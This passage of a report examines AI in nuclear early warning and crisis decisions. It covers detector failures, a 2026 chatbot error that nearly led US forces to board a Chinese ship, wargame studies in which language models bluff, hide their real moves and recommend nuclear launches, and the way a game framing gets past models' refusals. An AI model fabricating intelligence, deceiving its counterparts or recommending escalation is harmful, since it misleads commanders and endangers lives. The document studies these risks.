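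Shared software would do the most harm in a crisis. In the table's crisis case, an attack is 99 percent likely if two independent sensors both give a warning, and 17 percent likely if the two sensors share software. In both cases, the president would hear that satellites and radars had confirmed an attack.

### How machine-learning detectors fail

A machine-learning detector learns from examples, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Developers can use test flights and conventional missiles fired in wars, but these show little of what hundreds of missiles launched together would look like, so developers have to simulate the rest. Secrecy adds to the shortage. *Deep learning for automatic target recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, 2020) explains that infrared images of military ships are often too sensitive to use, so developers turn to synthetic images without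 knowing how well the detector will work on real ones.

Simulations tend to be too clean. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used both measured radar images of vehicles and carefully simulated ones, and the simulated images had more benign backgrounds. This is a particular problem for false alarms because many of them come from the background. Simulating new weapons also involves guesses about the enemy, and a model trained on simulated flights learns the manoeuvres that the programmers thought of. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, simulated a hypersonic missile that changes course in flight, unlike a ballistic missile, which follows a predictable arc.

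Detectors also get worse in unfamiliar conditions, by amounts that are hard to predict. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each network on two of three public collections of infrared images and tested it on the third. One network design wrongly flagged 15 pixels per million on one unfamiliar collection and 112 on another. These are not satellite images of missile launches, so the figures can't be used to estimate a warning system's error rate. But they show that a good result in one new setting is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in another.

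More data does not necessarily solve this. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested networks trained on radar images from fourteen different sets of viewing angles, with the total amount of data held constant. Accuracy depended on how far a new angle was from the nearest one in training, and the number of angles made no difference. Accuracy might similarly fall for a missile on an unusual path, however many ordinary launches the training data included.

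An ordinary classifier will also mislabel a new type of missile, because it must choose from the categories in its training data. *Radar HRRP Open Set Recognition* (2024) presents a method that can mark a target as unknown. That might be the most useful answer a classifier could give in nuclear warning. For example, "unknown" would have been a more accurate label than "Trident" for the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

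A detector's confidence scores can be unreliable in conditions it handles poorly. Zang and colleagues tested such scores using a radar on the Chinese coast at Yantai, which recorded buoys and cargo ships over three days as the sea grew rougher and calmer. They trained eight neural networks, each on a single recording of about a minute, and tested each on 70 others. If the scores were reliable, a detector with an average confidence of 90 percent would be right about 90 percent of the time. But error rates estimated from the scores were wrong by an average of 32 percentage points, in a measure that gives good and bad conditions equal weight. The scores were most misleading where the detectors performed worst, because they stayed confident while making mistakes.

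A detector can give an input a high score only because it resembles something in the training data. In *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), a detector in a simulated satellite mission repeatedly mistook small groups of islands for fires, once with 73 percent confidence, because the contrast between land and sea looked like the heat pattern of a fire. This kind of error is older than machine learning, as the false alarm at Thule showed when radar mistook the moon for a missile attack.

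It is also hard to find out what a neural network is responding to. Networks now score about 99 percent on a standard test of recognising military vehicles in radar images. But *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* recounts that earlier researchers trained a network on the background alone, and it still did better than chance. The test images all came from one grass field, and details of the background happened to correlate with particular vehicles. Someone could find such a mistake in a rule-based program by reading the rules, but with a neural network, researchers had to hide parts of the image and measure the remaining accuracy. Officers with a few minutes to assess a warning could not do that.

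Errors can also enter through the training data. Real radar datasets may contain wrongly labelled examples, and *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) addresses neural networks' tendency to memorise those labels along with the correct ones. An adversary might also corrupt the data deliberately, or design signals that a model will misread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists both among the ways to distort early-warning analysis, and adds that the tampering could go unnoticed because large models are opaque. Decoys and jamming have long worked against radars, but an enemy who finds one weakness in a model could exploit it at every site that runs the same model.

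### Where machine learning helps

These results don't show that older methods are safer. Fu and colleagues also tested six hand-built methods, which use fixed rules and no training data. These methods aren't sensitive to a change of setting in the way neural networks are, but they made many errors in every setting. On the hardest image collection, one of them found 70 percent of the targets and wrongly flagged 621 pixels per million. An ordinary neural network found 87 percent and wrongly flagged 112, even though the images were unfamiliar. A version designed for unfamiliar settings found 90 percent and wrongly flagged 42.

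The strongest evidence from missile warning itself is the Space Force trial that Sodders describes, in which software removed 80 percent of the false tracks. A cut that large would save operators a lot of work.

The filter lost no real tracks in the trial, but the trial may have included too few of them to rule out a small loss rate. If its 100,000 tracks had the same mix as daily operations, with about 1,200 false tracks for every real one, only about 80 were real. A filter that lost 1 percent of real tracks would still have more than a 40 percent chance of losing none of those 80. If the trial included a larger share of real tracks, the result is stronger. Losing 1 percent of real tracks at random would not hide a large attack. Removing every track from a new type of missile would be more dangerous, and we cannot tell from past tracks whether the filter would do that.

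Spotting failing sensors is a more promising use, because equipment breaks often enough to supply examples. Mishra and Reiner describe algorithms that learn from past records to predict equipment failures, and an engineer can confirm such a prediction by inspecting the part. Software can also check whether a detector still suits its surroundings. Zang and colleagues compared the overall mix of a detector's outputs with the mix of targets and background in its training data. This cut the 32-point error to about 2 points without requiring newly labeled data. The comparison makes most sense if targets are about as common in use as in training. They would not be for a missile-warning radar, and a mass attack would also change the mix, so the method might report a fault when the detector was correctly warning of an attack.

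Agahi recommends comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, which would probably work best for familiar missiles. There seem to be no public measurements of how much machine learning improves on the existing comparison, but similar work on gas leaks is encouraging. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system that searches for plumes in data from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Machine learning picks out shapes that look like plumes, and a separate physical model then scores each one by how the gas should absorb light. The system keeps false detections low and found 51 sources of carbon monoxide, the first that anyone had detected with that instrument. The physical model does not depend on the training data, so it can catch the learned part's mistakes. However, both parts use data from the same instrument, so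 neither would catch a fault in it.

Repeated observations also help reduce false alarms. The wildfire detector made a second recurring mistake, flagging bright desert at night, but in the example shown, later satellite passes removed all but the brightest of these false fires. A fire satellite can wait for another pass, whereas a missile-warning system can compare readings only over seconds or minutes. That would expose a stationary reflection but use some of the time leaders have to respond.

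Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. In 1995, the Russian operators apparently had not received Norway's notice of the launch, and even a perfect detector would not have given them that information.

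## How language models can mislead analysts and leaders in a crisis

A language model's mistakes can look like the work of an analyst or a military planner, because it writes whole sentences rather than the labels or scores a sensor classifier produces. It might give an officer a false claim about what an adversary is doing, or bad advice about how to respond. A false claim from a chatbot contributed to a real military operation in 2026. The public evidence on bad advice comes almost entirely from simulations.

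A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so it can produce a false claim as fluently as a true one. Giving it source documents helps, but it can still draw a conclusion that the documents don't support. Even rare errors can matter. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's figure for use of the Pentagon's generative AI platform. If each of those users had asked one question, an error rate of one in 100,000 would have produced about 20 errors that week.

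### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst with US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.

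Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the error, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN.

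The whole account comes from four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the components or misread an ambiguous item on the manifest.

One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a violent Chinese response to the boarding, a wider war and then a decision to use nuclear weapons. CNN's sources are not reported to have described any involvement of nuclear forces. Biddle's point that the error happened under direct human supervision is better supported, because a person asked the question, a person sent the report and other people acted on it.

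### Where a check could have caught the error

CNN's sources described only the check that finally worked. The other checks in the table are ones an intelligence organisation could reasonably make at each step.

| Step | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo | Ask a specialist whether the listed items have a nuclear use |
| Answer | The chatbot named nuclear components | Compare the answer with the manifest and the intercepted signals |
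| Drafting | The analyst used AI to produce a standard report | Label every conclusion that came from a chatbot |
| Circulation | The report spread through the military | Have a second analyst work from the original data, without seeing the answer |
| Planning | Commanders readied aircraft and a boarding team | Ask for confirmation from a source the chatbot had not used |
| Last review | Officials examined the underlying intelligence | This check caught the error |

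The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer reading a chatbot's reply would probably have asked where the claim came from, but Schuler notes that once the reply was in the usual format, it looked like a conventional intelligence product. The mix of open and classified material may also have made it seem that two sources agreed, although a single program had connected them.

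Officials caught the mistake partly because a boarding takes time to prepare. During a missile warning, nobody would have time to reread the raw intelligence. But a false report like this one would more likely do its harm earlier, by leading officers to expect an attack. At that stage, people might have hours or days to check it, but less reason to, because nobody would be about to act on it yet.

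*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before and that the armed services had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. The Pentagon has general principles that require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, but officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Under a Pentagon strategy from January 2026, all three million of its military and civilian personnel are to get AI models, at every level of classification.

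### The school in Minab

False intelligence can also arise without a language model. In late February 2026 a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

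Investigators blamed a missed note and unconnected databases for the targeting of the school, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* presents these findings alongside earlier reports that AI had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The reported findings do not include AI choosing the school, and the article gives no evidence on whether an AI system proposed it, but readers could easily conclude that AI chose it from seeing the two reports together.

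Some targeting experts think AI could have helped by, for example, comparing the database with public maps and flagging the school for a person to review. But a language model that relied on the old database would have called the school a naval facility, and might have described it convincingly. In the ship case, the error came from the chatbot, so officials could correct it by going back to the underlying intelligence, but in Minab the official record was itself out of date.

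### What models have done in simulated crises

A model with accurate facts could still recommend reckless action. Rivera and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work and adds that the escalations came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer ones have also used nuclear weapons in games.

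In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

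The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Payne found that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, did not restrain them, although full strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. A model under pressure sometimes reduced its violence, but none ever chose to make concessions or withdraw.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33 percent of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 percent. Payne describes a model that was passive in open-ended games but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. These percentages imply only six games of each kind for Claude, and four open-ended and eight deadline games for GPT-5.2, so the samples are small. Still, the change makes sense,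 because a player who is losing on the last turn has nothing to gain from restraint when the game ends before any later consequences.

The result from Payne's game suggests that telling a model "we must decide now or lose" could change its advice. It doesn't show how a model would respond to a president who has seven minutes to decide, because a deadline in the game limits the number of turns rather than the time available to think.

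Payne's game also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected side knew that this was unintended, so the other side had to judge whether it was seeing an accident or an attack. That is the closest any of these studies comes to a false alarm, but it differs because the opponent had taken the aggressive action, while in a false alarm there is no action at all.

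### A larger test with multiple-choice answers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model advised and sometimes added sentences to increase the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers.

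In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues worry that planning tools which suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

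The models also changed their answers when the team repeated a question. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek, the least consistent model, that figure was 42 percent. The team changed the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness in the model's choice of words, so a tool set to allow less randomness might vary less.

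An officer who asked such a model only once could not tell whether its answer was typical. Asking several times would take little effort and would reveal disagreement among the answers, but it would not reveal consistently bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added pressure did. Models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Part of this difference may reflect real policy, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. When the models advised China, they sometimes cited its policy of no first use. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference a bias because there is no neutral standard to compare it with.

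The difference could matter for tools that simulate an adversary's reactions, which Hays thinks might come later. If such a tool had the same tendency, it could lead American officers to expect nuclear threats from North Korea more often than the situation justified. This is only a possibility, because the benchmark's questions were about what each state should do, not what it would do.

### How wording changes the result

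Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got much more alarming numbers from a deliberately amoral game. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country in the last round, when its weapons are already armed. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, that a launch guarantees victory and that the other side cannot retaliate. It does not mention civilians or ethics.

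Touchent tested nine models in three versions of the game, in which the country the model advised was losing, level or already winning comfortably. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. Even when its side was certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Three models appear in both Touchent's study and the benchmark, with very different results.

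| Model | Launches in Touchent's game, in English | Nuclear use in the benchmark's escalation scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% in all three versions | Under 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83–100%, depending on the version | Under 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53–100%, depending on the version | 1.9% |

A statement like "GPT-5.2 would launch" or "GPT-5.2 would not launch" means little without a description of the test. Touchent removed almost every reason not to launch, including the risk of retaliation, which is central to real nuclear decisions. The experts who wrote the benchmark's scenarios drew on research into nuclear crises and deliberately left the best choice somewhat ambiguous.

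Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate in the winning version rose from 40 to 93 percent, although the original prompt was already in English. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. With both the prompt and the reasoning in Japanese, it was 7 percent.

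In Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. Such language was also associated with restraint in English, where Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs that included it and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but this is hard to test without access to the training data. Five of the nine models either launched in nearly every condition or showed no greater restraint in Japanese.

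Nobody would design a nuclear planning tool around Touchent's prompt, but a real tool would have some fixed instructions, and an official might write them without knowing how much they affected the advice. An instruction to focus on military effectiveness could lead the tool to leave out considerations that a leader would want to hear. Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from wording. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

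### From a game to an officer's tool

Models can respond differently when a prompt presents a decision as a game. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models tested answered when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A launch in the game is therefore poor evidence that the model would recommend one to a real leader. The refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. Military staffs often run exercises, and an officer could get an answer by describing a real crisis as one.

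Human players also know that they are in a game, so models are best compared with people playing the same one. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that models "can be more aggressive" than the experts and that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' responses. Payne describes the first finding more strongly, writing that the models were significantly more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons.

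None of the three studies from 2026 includes human players. Payne compares the models' behaviour with theories of how states act in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts can disagree sharply, so they would have needed answers from a wide range of people. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether choosing a nuclear threat in 8 or 22 percent of answers is high. The models' inconsistency is easier to judge, because even if experts disagree with each other, a commander would worry about a single adviser who changed their mind each time they heard the same question.

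An officer's tool would also differ from the models in these studies because it would have its own instructions, access to classified documents and perhaps limits on what it could recommend. Jensen and colleagues say that such a system needs its own tests and that their findings apply only to the versions they used. A person would also review the tool's output before any decision, but that protection could be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it.

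The simulations are most useful as warnings about how to test such tools. They show that a model can give opposite advice after a minor change in wording, so one reassuring answer proves very little. The launch rates do not estimate the probability that AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

### Could a model help leaders avoid escalation?

A leader in a crisis may see only two or three options, partly because the staff have had no time to prepare more. Language models can produce many options quickly. The US military has already tried this outside the nuclear field. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that worked on courses of action (alternative plans for a commander) at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. A similar tool could look for ways to reduce tension, or point out how an adversary might misread a planned move.

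Payne thinks AI simulations could be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning. Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, three members of the benchmark team, consider both the grand predictions and the alarm about AI overblown. They argue in *In War And Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make* (2026) that AI's effects depend on the people and institutions that use it.

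The benchmark offers a little evidence that some of the apparent aggression in multiple-choice tests may come from the choices on offer. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and suggest something else. The models did so 40 times, often combining options or attaching conditions, as in diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 suggestions had a nuclear element. In arms control, where models had often declined to cooperate, all 14 alternatives proposed conditional cooperation.

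No model in Payne's games ever made a concession. In 1962, a concession helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis, when John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A tool that behaved like Payne's models might leave such a concession off its list of options, and a leader who trusted the list could think that no compromise was available.

Leaders could reduce this risk by asking a language model specifically for compromises and ways to delay, and by treating its answers only as suggestions for human advisers to examine. A poor suggestion would then waste some staff time, whereas a false statement about the enemy could distort the whole discussion. This use seems most promising in a crisis that lasts for days. During a missile warning, no one would have time to examine a long list of ideas, and the most useful advice might be to wait for better evidence.

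## How operators respond to a machine's warning

An officer checking a machine's warning can accept a false one or reject a real one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). It could lead a warning crew to report a false attack as real. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer one's own judgment despite good evidence that the machine does better. People can also learn to ignore a system that has raised many false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect and could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter about this effect in 1980.

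### Experiments on following AI advice

The largest of these experiments, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), recruited about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

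People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. Some of the advice was right, so these figures don't measure how often the AI misled people.

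*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes directly. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

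| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the contradictions, including those in which the AI was right. The last row counts only wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice score. The table's 44 and 45 percent figures also understate how often people rejected right advice, because they include contradictions in which the AI was wrong. These rejections were not necessarily all due to distrust of AI, since some people may have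 been sure of their first answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the experiment, a good testing record is a sound reason to trust a system, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it didn't help the cadets. An official assurance could make trained people more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

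The comparison also can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a single course in 2025, while the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Soldiers, officers and other experts

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross found no automation bias among Israeli military personnel. They built a replica of an AI system used to recommend military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that the gap disappeared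 when participants received more detailed information, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result may not carry over to missile warning. A soldier who distrusts a target recommended by an AI system can refuse to strike, which feels cautious. An officer who dismisses a missile warning might leave the country open to attack, so caution could push them towards believing the warning. The experiment also compared people's willingness to strike rather than their ability to notice a wrong recommendation.

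Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. This suggests that their trust varies with the system, but the survey doesn't show what they would do if a system gave them a wrong recommendation and they had five minutes to respond.

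Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel do the job of identifying aircraft with a decision aid, and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently from the public. The West Point results cast some doubt on this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. But expertise does not always protect people. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong software recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

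None of these experiments tested a missile-warning crew. Such crews know their equipment and work as a team, which should help them spot faults. But they have never seen a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how a true warning differs from a convincing false one. The experiments are good evidence that capable people make both kinds of error, but they provide little evidence of how often a warning crew would make them.

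### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts these as two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, an 18 percent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

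Part of the problem was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at some point. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. The IFF (identification friend or foe) radio system, which aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defence units, and their operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

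In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the air was more crowded and objects were harder to identify. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

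After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

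An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley argues persuasively that this was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The system needed a human action before it could fire, but the person who took that action did not intend to fire.

The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's organisation how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nuclear warning crews face a similar problem, but they may go their whole careers without the minute of panic.

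### The Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The ships had been defending themselves against drones and missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew took the returning jets for incoming threats, partly because they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A Navy investigation published in December 2025 found that the mistake was avoidable. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describe its findings on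 the ship's equipment:

- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
- IFF displays sometimes showed old data or omitted the newest type of friendly signal. By one account, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.
- The ship had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

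The crew did not clearly know which of these functions were working. The investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The lack of a friendly reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if IFF is working. The crew therefore seem to have trusted a system that had given no useful answer, which is closer to an error of omission than to following a wrong recommendation.

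Confusion also delayed the order to cease fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not give the order for almost five minutes. The captain of the Gettysburg had little grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped to plan that day's strikes. Investigators also found that crews in the group often worked long shifts on little sleep, but they were describing the wider set of accidents during the deployment and did not name this as a specific cause of the shootdown.

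The Patriot and Gettysburg cases are relevant to AI because they show how trained people handle a machine's identification when they are under attack and can't easily check it. Neither case shows a failure of modern machine learning. Patriot's automatic mode used logic inherited from the 1970s, and the published findings on the Gettysburg concern data links, identification equipment, software defects and the crew's training.

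Crews can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

### Distrust as a safeguard

Podvig counts the Soviet crews' distrust of their equipment among the main reasons that false alarms did not become more dangerous. The crews processed the information and judged whether it was trustworthy. They also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made a sudden alarm less believable.

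This distrust would have been a weakness in a real attack. In the mid-1970s, nearly all the missile command centres ignored a false alert order. Had the order been genuine, their distrust might have kept much of the force off alert. The Soviet Union could tolerate sceptical crews because its leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. A state that relied on launch on warning would lose much of its decision time while its officers argued about whether the warning was real.

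Better equipment might remove this caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A polished display could plausibly add to the effect, though none of these experiments tested how a display's appearance affects trust. In June 1980 officers could see that the numbers on their screens were nonsense, but a neat map with missile tracks and a confidence score might have given them fewer signs that something was wrong.

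A more accurate system would also give crews fewer false alarms to judge. The number of false alarms a crew believes is the number it receives multiplied by the share it believes. Suppose a crew gets ten false alarms a year and believes one in a hundred, or one every ten years. If new software cut the total to one a year, the crew would believe false alarms more often than before only if it came to believe more than one in ten. A less sceptical crew would be more likely to believe a real warning too.

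But this calculation treats all false alarms alike. Software will probably remove the ones the crew would have dismissed anyway, such as a bright cloud that doesn't move. If the convincing ones remain, such as the test data that looked like a full Soviet attack in 1979, the crew could believe just as many false alarms as before while getting less practice at doubting them. Greater accuracy is still worth having, but a large drop in false alarms is weak evidence of safety unless it includes the convincing ones.

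### What a human in the loop can check

Requiring human approval prevents a computer fault from launching a weapon by itself, as long as the person understands what their action will do, which the Patriot director did not. It also makes someone accountable. Whether approval prevents a mistaken launch depends on what the person can find out before giving it.

An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has no separate evidence about whether an attack is under way. They can reject the warning because an attack seems unlikely, as Petrov partly did, but a false intelligence report could make an attack seem more likely. Independent data are much more useful, and the officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all had some.

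The aircraft experiments included a rough version of this problem. In the harder rounds, one of the aircraft's identifying features was completely hidden, so people could not always tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds when they measured automation bias because following advice they could not check isn't clearly a mistake. An officer with no separate data to check a warning against would be in the same position, and more training in scepticism would not provide that data.

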